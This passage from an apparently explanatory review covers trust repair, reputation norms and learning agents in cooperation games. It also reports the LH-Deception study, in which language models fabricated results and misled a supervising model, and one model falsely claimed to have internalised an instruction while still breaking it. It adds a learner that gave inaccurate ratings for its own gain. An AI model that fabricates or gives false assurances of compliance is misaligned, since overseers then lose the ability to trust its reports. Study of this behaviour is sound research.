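| 1/16 | 4 | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 0 | 4 | 78% | 40% | 53% |

Cooperation was lowest in the first row, the only one in which constant defection is the sole equilibrium. In the last three rows, which have the same payoffs, a few errors made people much more lenient without reducing cooperation. After a partner's first defection, players kept cooperating 42% of the time when there were no errors and 77% of the time when one action in sixteen went wrong. Many wrote afterwards that they had taken the first defection for a mistake. Cooperation fell when the error rate was one in eight.

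The payoffs in the second row match the trading payoffs except in scale. With these payoffs, most players were lenient but few were forgiving. They typically tolerated one or two bad rounds in a row, then stopped cooperating for good. This result may overstate how unforgiving they were, because the games lasted about eight rounds on average, too short to distinguish a long punishment from a permanent one.

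Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay lose-shift in any treatment, even where it was an equilibrium. They had suspected that people would find it strange to cooperate right after both sides had defected. In the games with errors where cooperation was an equilibrium, at most 9% of players used tit-for-tat. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in those games, and the successful strategies were lenient. Even so, between 14% and 23% of players always defected when one action in eight went wrong.

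Some players described a plan to cooperate at first and then defect, hoping that their partner would blame the defection on random error. The estimated share of players using this strategy was not significant, so players may have considered it more often than they used it.

The main result seems solid, as a 2016 replication by Camerer and colleagues found a significant effect in the same direction, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Other experiments also favour generosity. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner that followed strict tit-for-tat, and argued for a more generous response. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, by Klapwijk and Van Lange, suggests that generosity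 works partly by communicating trust.

### Repairing trust between people

A partner that cheated on purpose can try to regain trust by changing its behaviour, making promises or apologising. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, compared these remedies in a trust game with 262 participants. In each of seven rounds, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, who would receive $18 and decide how much to return. The partner was fictitious. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

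Half the participants also received a lie before each of the first two rounds, namely that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, participants received a promise to return $9 from then on, an apology, both, or no message. The effects on how many participants passed the money were:

- Good conduct alone restored trust when the partner had not lied.
- A promise raised passing by 58 percentage points in the third round if the partner had not lied. By the sixth round, the difference had shrunk to an insignificant 7 points, because people who received no promise had seen the good conduct for themselves.
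- The same promise did far less after a lie. Its effect in the third round was 51 points smaller.
- An apology had no significant effect.
- Lying lowered the estimated long-run rate of passing by 37 points among people who received no promise or apology.

Schweitzer and colleagues attribute the last result to what the lie reveals about intent. A partner that returns nothing might have misunderstood the game or acted on impulse, but one that first promises $12 seems to have planned to keep the money. The false promise therefore gave participants evidence about the earlier distinction between error and intent.

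Averaged over all the message conditions, lying raised a cheating partner's earnings from $8.53 to $12.10 per round in the first two rounds, but lowered them from $6.48 to $3.95 in the next four. Over all six rounds, a partner that lied would have made about $40, compared with about $43 for one that cheated without lying, though lying could have been more profitable in a shorter relationship.

The finding that trust never fully recovers from deception should be treated with caution, because the long-run figure comes from a statistical model that extends the trend beyond the rounds people played. The lies also raised the rate of passing in the second round by 35 points, so deceived participants lost money more often, and those losses may explain part of the lasting damage. However, the design made recovery easier than it often is, because participants learned what the partner would have returned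 even when they didn't pass. Outside the laboratory, an agent that stops dealing with a cheat may never find out that the cheat has reformed.

The apology's failure may also be specific to this experiment, where the apology included no explanation or offer of compensation. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

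People also seem to lose trust in machines that repeatedly make mistakes. In *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, Wadley describes a study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. The participants had reason to trust it less, since its record was getting worse.

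### Violations and repair between artificial agents

*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how deception affects trust when both sides are language models. One model, the performer, worked through 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, with up to three attempts at each. Random events put it under pressure, such as the loss of survey data it needed. A second model supervised the work, gave feedback and updated a trust score between −1 and 1, starting at 0. After the last task, a third model audited the whole history for falsehoods, omissions and evasions.

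The researchers ran each of 11 models as the performer 20 times. The auditor flagged deception in 21% of Claude Sonnet 4's interactions, the lowest rate, and in 79% of DeepSeek V3-0324's, the highest. Fabrication was the most common form of deception. Models that deceived more had lower trust scores, and DeepSeek V3-0324's average was below −0.75. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

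Xu and colleagues conclude that deception erodes trust, but their main evidence is a correlation across models. The supervisor never saw the auditor's verdicts, and poor work might both lower the supervisor's trust and lead the performer to make things up to hide its failures. The supervisor's satisfaction with the work fell along with its trust, which fits this explanation. Trust also had few consequences for the performer because the supervisor's satisfaction determined whether a task was complete, so the performer had less reason to protect its standing than a trader who could lose a partner.

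An auditor with access to the whole history found 7.1% more cases of deception than one that judged only the step after each event. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give an identifier when it cited documents. The model eventually replied that it had internalised the requirement, but it kept citing incorrectly. A supervisor that believed this assurance would have trusted the model more, even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

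There is very little evidence on how trust is repaired between artificial agents. Xu and colleagues did not test whether an apology or compensation would restore the supervisor's trust, and the robot study measured people's trust. The simulations of forgiving strategies used artificial agents, but these followed fixed rules and exchanged no messages. Results from people may not apply to artificial agents. An apology takes a language model no effort to write, and friendly messages made the models in Buyl and colleagues' experiments easier to persuade, so an apology might restore trust too readily.

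Penance would be harder to fake than an apology. Suppose A has cheated B, and B will resume trading only after a round in which A delivers its hour and B withholds its own. If A alternates between cheating and penance, it gets 3 and then 0, an average of 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get from steady cooperation. If B accepted apologies instead, A could cheat and apologise every round and get 3 each time. An agent that means to cooperate from then on also benefits from doing penance if δ is above one half, because it gives up 1 compared with another round of mutual cheating and gains 1 in every later round.

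## How reputation supports cooperation between strangers

Penance repairs trust only if the two agents meet again. In a large market they may never do so, and an agent that has been cheated then has no chance to retaliate. Other agents may still hear about the cheating and treat the cheater accordingly, which is the idea of indirect reciprocity.

### How much others need to know

In a chain of donation games, each donor decides whether to give up c so that a recipient gets b. A can help B on Monday, C can help A on Tuesday, D can help C on Wednesday, and so on. No pair meets twice, so A never gets anything back from B.

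Suppose each donor learns with probability q what the recipient did the day before. It refuses a recipient that it knows to have refused, and helps everyone else. If A refuses B, A saves c, but C then refuses A with probability q. A does better to help if qb > c, or

q > c/b.

With b = 2 and c = 1, A does better by cooperating only if C has a better than even chance of learning what A did. Refusing saves A 1, but loses it an average of 1.2 at q = 0.6 and only 0.8 at q = 0.4. The condition resembles the one for tit-for-tat, δ ≥ c/b, with the chance of C finding out in place of the chance of meeting again.

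In most models, agents act as donors and recipients in random order. This doesn't change the result, because an agent is a recipient once, on average, before it next acts as a donor and can earn a new reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that a good reputation is worth exactly b if everyone knows everyone's reputation and donors are judged without regard to their earlier reputation.

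Donors here help recipients they know nothing about. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) makes the same assumption in a model of Q-learners. If donors instead refused everyone they knew nothing about, the threshold for q would be the same, but they would refuse many agents with good records. If donors always refuse, a good reputation brings no benefit, so universal refusal is an equilibrium however much agents know about each other.

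### Image scoring and its flaw

Agents also need an assessment rule, which turns an action into a good or bad reputation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest one, image scoring, in 1998. Helping raises the donor's score and refusing lowers it, whoever the recipient is.

A donor who refuses to help a cheat can look like a cheat too. Suppose A refused to help B, and C, who knows this, must decide whether to help A. C is supposed to refuse, since otherwise A's refusal has no consequences, but D will see only that C refused somebody. By refusing, C saves 1 but loses 2q on average, so whenever q is high enough to make helping worthwhile at all, C does better to help A. If every donor reasons this way, nobody punishes cheats, and agents gain by cheating.

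If donors follow the rule anyway, one accident can set off a chain of refusals. A tries to help B and fails, so C refuses A, D refuses C, and E refuses D. The refusals stop only when a donor fails to learn what its recipient did. At q = 0.8, an accident leads to four further refusals on average, and this number rises as donors become better informed.

### Standing and stern judging

Observers can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one if they also consider the recipient's reputation. The economist Robert Sugden described a rule of this kind, called standing, in 1986. The table compares a simple version of it with image scoring and with a stricter rule called stern judging.

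| Donor's action | Recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Under both new rules, C can refuse A and remain good, so D helps C and the accident leads to only one refusal. A becomes good again by helping the next good recipient it meets.

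The two rules differ in how strongly they discourage helping a cheat. If everyone knows everyone's reputation, C loses 1 by helping A under simple standing, because C would have stayed good without helping. Under stern judging, C loses 3, which is the same 1 plus a good reputation worth 2. Glynatsi and colleagues found that cooperation is stable under the two rules for exactly the same payoffs and error rates. They suggest that stern judging has done better in evolutionary simulations because it creates a larger payoff gap between agents that follow the rule and agents that break it.

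Both rules require observers to know more than image scoring does. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that earlier models allowed for donors who don't know a recipient's reputation but assumed that observers always know it. An observer who doesn't know A's reputation cannot tell whether C was right to refuse to help A.

### The leading eight

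In 2004 and 2006, the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa published a search through all rules of a more general kind, in which the verdict can also depend on the donor's earlier reputation. The donor and the recipient each have one of two reputations, and the donor has two possible actions, so there are eight situations to judge and 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. The donor's choice can also depend on both reputations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 combinations.

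Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations that keep a population cooperating and that no other way of acting can displace. They found eight, now called the leading eight, which agree on three principles:

- A donor that helps a good recipient is good, even if it was bad before.
- A donor that refuses a good recipient is bad.
- A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good.

These principles determine five of the eight verdicts. The other three apply when a good donor helps a bad recipient, when a bad donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor refuses to help a bad recipient. Each of these three verdicts can be either good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules, including simple standing and stern judging.

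Stability here means that if everyone follows the rule, a rare agent that acts differently earns less. For the leading eight, this holds whenever b > c, provided that errors are very rare and everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. Stability doesn't mean that a population of defectors would adopt the rule. It also doesn't cover agents that judge others differently, because with public reputations everyone shares the same view of each agent.

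Glynatsi and colleagues worked out how much error the rules can withstand. For simple standing and stern judging, the condition is

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the probability that the group assigns the wrong reputation, μₑ is the probability that an attempt to help fails, and ε is the probability that a refusal passes for help. If unnoticed refusals are the only errors, 1 − ε is the chance of being found out, and the condition is again q > c/b. If μ and μₑ are both 5%, a donor with the running payoffs needs a 58% chance of being found out instead of 50%. Another of the eight, called staying, tolerates the most error.

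Another 16 rules let a bad donor recover its reputation without helping anyone. This makes a bad reputation less of a burden, so these rules are stable only if b > 2c. The payoffs in the running example just fail to meet this condition.

### When opinions are private

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this public model to a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. Without one, each agent keeps its own opinions, so two agents can disagree about a third, and stern judging then spreads the disagreement.

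Suppose all agents follow stern judging, start with a good reputation, and watch every encounter. E makes a single mistake in the first encounter.

| Event | What the others conclude | What E concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A helps B, but E sees a refusal | A is good | A is bad |
| C helps A | C is good | C is bad |
| D helps C | D is good | D is bad |
| E refuses D | E is bad | E is good |
| F refuses E | F is good | F is bad |

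After five encounters, E disagrees with the others about five agents, including itself, although everyone has followed the rule and nobody has made a second mistake. Some disagreements disappear by chance. For example, if A next helps an agent that E still considers good, E will consider A good again.

Under stern judging, disagreement between observers persists on average. Two observers agree about a donor exactly when they agree about the recipient, unless one of them misperceives the donor's action. A misperception by exactly one of them turns agreement into disagreement, or disagreement into agreement. In the long run, the two therefore become equally common, however rare misperceptions are, just as errors reduce cooperation between two tit-for-tat players to one half. Observers' opinions are then no better than coin tosses, so an agent gets help about half the time whatever it does and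 has no reason to help anyone.

Simple standing limits the spread of disagreement because it counts every act of help as good, so disagreement can spread only through refusals to help. In the second row, E would have approved of C despite its low opinion of A.

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated all of the leading eight under these conditions. Agents saw 90% of others' encounters and misperceived 5% of the actions they saw. Each rule was tested separately in a population of 50, where agents could follow that rule, always help or always refuse, and tended to copy others that earned more. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, a much more favourable ratio than in the running example. The table lists the three verdicts on which the rules differ and how much of the population followed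 each rule in the long run.

| Rule | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Share following the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | under 1% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | under 1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | under 1% |
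| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50% |

The four rules that almost disappeared give a bad agent a good reputation for refusing to help another bad agent, so a defector can earn one just by meeting another defector. In a population where a third of the agents always refused to help, followers of these four rules considered between 31% and 50% of those agents good. The 50% for L8 is misleading, because its followers came to regard everyone as bad and never helped.

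Consistent standing was the most successful rule, but across a range of payoffs and error rates, populations that could adopt it rarely cooperated more than 65% of the time. A single disagreement always resolved itself, but so slowly that new errors accumulated in the meantime.

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) traces these failures to one quantity, how closely agents' opinions match. It proves that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent. Suppose A thinks B is bad. If an observer's opinion of B is independent of A's, A's refusal to help B is as likely to look unjustified to the observer as a refusal to help anyone else. A should therefore treat all recipients alike, helping everyone if it gains more from a good reputation than it loses by helping, and nobody if it doesn't.

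Partial agreement about reputations may be enough to sustain cooperation, but only for some payoffs. If everyone watches every encounter and errors are rare, simple standing is stable when the benefit b is between c and 2c. A larger benefit usually makes cooperation easier, but there is an upper limit here because an agent that considers a recipient bad can expect any other observer to agree only about half the time. Refusing to help saves c but loses a good reputation worth b about half the time, so helping everyone is better when b is more than 2c. Agents then stop refusing cheats, and defectors can invade. The payoffs in the running example are exactly at this upper limit.

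### Ways to restore agreement

The most direct way to make agents agree about reputations is for everyone to adopt a single observer's verdict. The observer can still be wrong, but then all agents make the same mistake, so the results for public reputations apply. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) compares this arrangement to times when small parties of travellers brought the news. The arrangement works only if the observer reaches everyone and reports honestly.

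Gossip can reduce disagreement about reputations. In the model that Murase and Hilbe analyse, agents first judge each other privately, then gossip, sometimes replacing their opinion of a third party with someone else's. When helping has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, and the error rate is 2%, stern judging is stable only if gossip removes about 27% of the disagreement that independent opinions would produce. If the benefit is five times the cost, 11% is enough. At the 27% threshold, stern judging is stable, but agents help in only about two thirds of encounters and need to gossip more to do better. Agreement also becomes harder to reach as a group grows, which may limit how large a group can be before reputation no longer sustains cooperation.

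Under stern judging, high ratings can decay even when agents reach agreement by averaging everyone's opinions. In Mun and colleagues' model, opinions and help can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose everyone agrees that each agent's rating is 0.9. Under stern judging, a donor that helps such a recipient by 0.9 gets a new rating of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ratings then fall to about 0.70 and 0.58 before settling at 0.5. Under simple standing, the rating rises from 0.9 to 0.91 and slowly returns to 1.

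Only four of the leading eight rules, L1, L3, L4 and L7, keep cooperation stable against errors in this model. They are the ones that approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient. Agreement is therefore not enough if the rule amplifies small doubts. Gossip can make stern judging work where averaging cannot, probably because an agent that copies an opinion still judges others as clearly "good" or "bad". Another weakness of averaging is that slightly different assessment rules can spread because nothing penalises them.

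Graded reputation scores can absorb errors without any communication. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) argue for them in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 5 and donors help any recipient with at least 3. A single misperception lowers an agent's score from 5 to 4, which changes nobody's behaviour, and the agent's next act of help restores it. This works only if observers are right more often than wrong. It also lets an agent with a perfect score refuse to help twice and still receive help.

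The last remedy is tolerance. Under a rule called generous scoring, observers judge only the action, as in image scoring, but overlook some refusals. Without errors, they overlook a share 1 − c/b of refusals, which is one half with the running payoffs and the same as the safe limit for generous tit-for-tat. Refusing then saves a donor 1 and loses the donor 1 on average, so donors lose nothing by punishing cheats. Murase and Hilbe identify this rule as the exception among rules for independent opinions, because helping conditionally does no worse than any other strategy. But every other strategy earns the same, so the population can drift towards helping everyone, and defectors can then take over.

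All these models assume that agents are equally prone to error. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) gave each agent its own probability of misjudging others. Under stern judging, careful and careless agents ended up with the same reputation, because half of all opinions about any agent were good. L8 penalised careless agents the most, so Le and Baek argue that it offers the best protection against them. That protection does not seem to justify using L8, which also produces the least cooperation of the eight norms.

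### Which information people use

People clearly pay attention to whether someone has helped others. It is less clear whether they also consider the recipient's reputation, as the norms of standing and stern judging require. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, review the earlier experiments, whose results conflict.

In a donation game run by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2001), some players saw only a recipient's past actions, while others also saw how that recipient's own recipients had behaved. The extra information made no difference to how players treated someone who had refused to help a defector. The result fits image scoring, and Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing may demand too much memory. In a later experiment by Aljaž Ule and colleagues, people could buy the extra information for a small fee. Among those who helped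 conditionally, about twice as many relied on the recipient's actions alone as used both kinds of information.

Other studies found that people do use the extra information, but mainly to judge refusals. In experiments by Swakman and colleagues, participants were more likely to help someone who had refused a bad recipient than someone who had refused a good one. Gary Bolton and colleagues found that people cooperated most when they had both kinds of information.

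Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate donors from 0 to 100 in 16 imagined encounters. Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one, and donors who helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than those who helped a bad one. They judged refusing a bad recipient as roughly neutral, whereas it counts as fully good under the leading eight norms. Their ratings look more like a milder form of simple standing than like stern judging, under which helping a bad recipient is as bad as refusing a good one.

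The researchers also sorted participants into two groups by their taste in paintings. When a donor had helped, the recipient's reputation mattered about 6 points more if donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group. When a donor had refused, group membership made no clear difference.

Rating strangers in a story is easier than keeping track of them while playing for money, which may explain why these participants used information that Milinski's participants ignored. Their ratings also didn't match what they said they would do. They said they would rather help donors who had refused a good recipient than donors who had refused a bad one, the reverse of what standing and stern judging prescribe. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. Since the choices were hypothetical, the experiment is worth repeating with real money.

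## How learning agents acquire reputation rules

The models of indirect reciprocity described so far give agents a rule for judging others and are used to test whether that rule is stable. A learning agent starts without such a rule. It sees a label on its partner but doesn't know what the label means, and it can learn whether to act on the label only from its own rewards.

### Agreeing on what a label means

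Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that learning agents have to coordinate on both what a reputation label means and how to assign it.

Suppose a central observer applies stern judging and marks good agents 1 and bad agents 0. If all agents help only partners marked 1, everyone keeps a 1 and gets help. If they all help only partners marked 0, every act of help earns a 0, so everyone still gets help. Agents can therefore cooperate using either mark as the signal to help, as long as they all use the same one.

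Let x be the share of agents that help only partners marked 1, and y the share that help only partners marked 0. An agent marked 1 then gets (x − y)b more per encounter than an agent marked 0. Helping a partner marked 1 costs c and earns a 1 instead of a 0, so it is worthwhile if

x − y > c/b.

With the payoffs in the running example, x has to exceed y by more than one half. If agents start with random rules, x and y are about equal, so a label of 1 brings no benefit and agents learn to refuse everyone. Both x and y then shrink, and the label never becomes useful.

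Anastassacos and colleagues first studied this problem in isolation, with ten Q-learners and a central observer that applied stern judging. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. When the benefit of help was five times its cost, the agents hardly cooperated, and stern judging did no better than a rule that marked everyone bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy others that earn more, had predicted at least 70% cooperation at that ratio. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the learners reached only about 40% cooperation.

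### Fixed agents and an introspective bonus

Agents that already follow the rule can make the label valuable. Anastassacos and colleagues replaced some of the learners with fixed agents that helped only good partners. At b = 5c, the condition above requires more than 20% of partners to follow this rule. In a group of ten, one fixed agent makes up 11% of a learner's possible partners, and two make up 22%, which is enough to meet the condition.

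The experimental results fit this calculation well. One fixed agent made little difference, but with two, the learners learned to cooperate reliably. Their average reward stayed near zero for about 400 episodes, then rose to about 3.75 within another 150, compared with 4 for full cooperation. All the learners ended up following the same rule as the fixed agents. In groups of other sizes, it was also enough for about 20% of the agents to be fixed. The calculation ignores the learners' random exploration, so the close match may be partly luck.

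The second remedy, an introspective bonus, makes an agent's reward a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get from playing a copy of itself, with weight w on the imagined payoff. If the copy makes the same move as the agent, cooperating lowers the actual payoff by c and raises the imagined one by b − c. Cooperating therefore increases the agent's reward if w is above c/b, whatever the real partner does, so the bonus can reward cooperation without reputation.

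Introspection raised cooperation to as much as 75% at b = 5c, but agents still learned different meanings for the labels. With w = 0.6, about 45% of agents learned to help only good partners, 37.5% learned to help only bad ones, and 12.5% always defected. Here w is the weight on introspection, as in the paper's text and results, although the paper's formula puts it on the actual payoff. An evenly mixed group could not have cooperated 75% of the time, so most groups probably settled on one meaning, which varied from group to group. Combining the bonus with a 5% share of fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90%.

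### Agreeing on how to judge

Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the central observer. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labelled both players, and it learned to do this through the same Q-learning updates. A judge gets no reward for judging well and benefits only if its labels eventually change how other agents treat it. The labels other judges assign affect it much more directly.

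Without help, the agents always ended up defecting. Even when half the population was fixed agents, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding introspection (w = 0.6) raised cooperation to 80%, but this is a lot of help for agents that are meant to learn the rules themselves.

Three quarters of these learners came to judge by image scoring, and about a fifth marked everyone bad. Image scoring discourages agents from punishing cheats, but it may have persisted because half the agents punished cheats regardless and because introspection rewarded the learners for cooperating. The result therefore doesn't show that image scoring would be stable among learners without those two conditions.

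The failure with a central observer also depends on the learning algorithm. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that 500 Q-learners learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing, without fixed agents or a bonus. Under image scoring and two other rules, they came to defect. In the populations that cooperated, defection and conditional helping competed at first, but once enough agents helped conditionally, the rest quickly followed.

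Chiva Gil compared several versions of the algorithm and found that randomness in the updates helped populations get past this point, as did a learning rate that depends on how often the agent has tried an action in a given situation. These results come from a three-page summary of doctoral work and need fuller reporting, but they cast doubt on whether the earlier failure applies to Q-learning in general.

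### Why rewards say so little about reputation

Suppose A helps B on Monday. B rates A, C sees the rating on Wednesday, and C helps A because of it. By then A has had several other encounters, each of which affected its income. A has to work out how much of Wednesday's payoff came from helping B on Monday.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. C's decision to help A also changes C's reputation, which changes how others treat C. That treatment may then change how C's partners later rate A. The number of these paths of influence grows very quickly with the number of agents and encounters.

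When an ordinary reinforcement learner helps another agent, it is certain to lose some reward immediately, while the benefit arrives later and is mixed with the effects of everyone else's choices. The learner can therefore easily conclude that giving nothing is safest, even if helping selectively would earn much more reward.

### The reciprocity gradient

Lin and colleagues calculate an action's effect by following it through the chain of ratings instead of estimating it from total rewards. In their game, a donor chooses how much to give on a scale from 0 to 1, and the recipient then publishes a rating of the donor on the same scale. The ratings have no fixed meaning for the learning agent, so it has to learn their value.

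The simplest chain has one rating and one later partner. Let a be the amount that A gives to B, φ_B(a) the rating that B publishes, and π_C the amount that C gives to an agent with that rating. A's total payoff is

−ca + bπ_C(φ_B(a)),

and it changes with a at the rate

−c + b × (change in C's help per unit of rating) × (change in A's rating per unit of help).

With the running payoffs, suppose B's rating of A rises by 0.8 per unit of help A gives, and C's help to A rises by 0.9 per unit of rating. A's payoff then changes by −1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.44 per unit of help, so A should give more. If B has a bad reputation and uses the stern judging rule, helping B might lower A's rating by 0.8 per unit. A's payoff then changes by −2.44 per unit of help, so A should give less. An agent that follows these rates learns to discriminate between recipients without anyone telling it which reputations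 are good.

A doesn't know B's and C's rules, so it has to estimate them. The method works as follows:

1. A plays a batch of games and records who met whom, what each agent gave and how it rated others.
2. A fits two models for every other agent, one predicting how much the agent gives and the other how it rates. It adjusts each model to reduce the squared error of its predictions.
3. A freezes these models and replays the recorded pairings on its own computer, with the models in place of the other agents.
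4. At the end of each replay, A calculates how its total reward would change with each number in its own policies. This derivative passes through every rating and every later decision in the replay, so A doesn't have to list the paths.
5. A adjusts its policies, repeats the replay several times, and then returns to real games to update its models.

A uses the same method to learn how to rate others. Rating B gives A no immediate reward, but it affects how B and others behave later, and the derivative includes those effects.

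In the most demanding test, the other agents were of two kinds. One kind always refused to help, and the other helped more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner had to build its own reputation and give useful partners good ratings. It reached 99% of the full-cooperation reference, as it did when it had direct access to the other agents' true rules. Three standard methods for continuous actions and LR2, a reputation-based method described below, failed to adapt their behaviour to the partner. The researchers plotted the learned policies of two of these four methods, and both gave almost nothing to anyone.

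The 99% figure depended partly on meeting the same agents again. When each pair met only once in each role, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. The learner still made good choices about whom to help, but it gave everyone the same rating. Ratings probably helped most when they benefited the learner in its own later dealings with the same partner. Since reputation is supposed to support cooperation between strangers, 79% seems the more relevant figure.

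Larger populations seem to be less of a problem. As Lin and colleagues increased the population from 5 to 30, a learner facing stern judges stayed between 93% and 95% of the reference. These judges followed smooth versions of the rule, which have derivatives that are easier to calculate than those of abrupt verdicts.

However, the other agents never learned. The experiments show that one agent can find a good response to an established population, but not that a society of such agents would be stable. If every agent used the method, their models of each other would keep going out of date, which is the problem opponent shaping tries to address.

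A good response isn't always cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma against stern judges, the learner sometimes defected against partners with good reputations to get the temptation payoff. It also learned to give whatever ratings increased its income, whether or not they were accurate. It would need another reason to rate accurately, such as a penalty for misleading others.

### Building the value of reputation into the reward

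Two other methods let the rules arise among the learners. The first, LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward), comes from Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for rating its neighbours. It trains the first policy on

βr + (1 − β)Pr,

where r is its payoff from the game, P is its reputation between 0 and 1, and β sets how much of the payoff is unaffected by reputation. With β = 0.5, an agent with a perfect reputation counts its full payoff, while an agent with the worst reputation counts only half.

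An agent learns to rate its neighbours from how they treat it after they have adjusted to earlier ratings. It compares its payoff from each neighbour with its average payoff from all of them. (The printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which makes them cancel, so the program presumably uses each difference separately.) Another term penalises the agent for rating others differently than their other raters do.

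Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid where each played with its four nearest neighbours. The table gives the share of cooperation after training, with R = 1 and P = 0. Agents in one comparison group saw only their neighbours' past actions. Those in the other also learned to rate their neighbours and saw the ratings, but trained on their ordinary payoffs.

| Game | T and S | Past actions only | Ratings, ordinary payoffs | LR2 |
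|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Chicken | 1.1, 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Chicken | 1.3, 0.3 | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| Stag hunt | 0.9, −0.1 | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Stag hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 28% | 99% | 100% |

Ratings alone were enough for cooperation when the temptation to defect was small. The rescaled reward mattered mainly in the harder prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation disappeared without it.

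One of the harder settings, with T = 1.37 and S = −0.33, helps explain why. Cooperators there ended up with an average reputation of about 0.75 and defectors with less than 0.1. With β = 0.5 and a defector's reputation of 0.1, an agent facing a cooperator gets a rescaled reward of 0.88 for cooperating and 0.75 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets −0.29 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Each agent now does best by matching the other's move, so the rescaling has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

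This fits what happened on the grid. Cooperation declined at first because defectors did well until agents learned to rate them. Clusters of cooperators then survived and expanded as the ratings improved. The fixed neighbourhoods may be essential, because an isolated cooperator would still lose.

Some agreement between raters also helped, and cooperation was highest when the penalty for disagreement had a weight of 0.2. At T = 1.37, cooperation was lowest when agreement counted as much as the rating reward, perhaps because agents then gave too little weight to their own experience.

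LR2 avoids the question of what a label means by rewarding agents for having a high reputation score. The agents still have to learn who deserves a high score, but not why they should want one. A developer who controls every agent could choose such a reward, but an agent that cares only about its actual payoff would have no reason to adopt it.

Under this reward, a cooperator that meets a defector takes the full loss if its reputation is perfect, but only half the loss if its reputation is zero. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this discourages reputable agents from cooperating while norms are still forming.

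LR2 did much worse in the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Song and colleagues than in the original experiments, but neither group repeated the original conditions. Lin and colleagues put one LR2 agent among others that never learned, so the others could not learn from its ratings. They also found that the published code by default adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff instead of rescaling the payoff, and they tested that version. Song and colleagues used the rescaled reward but paired agents at random, which removes the fixed neighbourhoods that seem to protect cooperators.

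### Learning reputation from ordinary rewards

Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), does not change the payoffs. Each agent keeps its own score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shares its scores with its neighbours in a network. One part of the agent combines its scores with its neighbours' scores. A second part updates the agent's score for its partner after an encounter, using the pair's last two encounters, and a third determines whether the agent cooperates.

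A score is useful only if it helps predict a partner's conduct, but that conduct also depends on scores. During play, the agent acts on the score it had before the encounter, whereas during training it feeds the revised score into its policy so that the game's rewards can directly adjust both the decision and the rule that produced the score.

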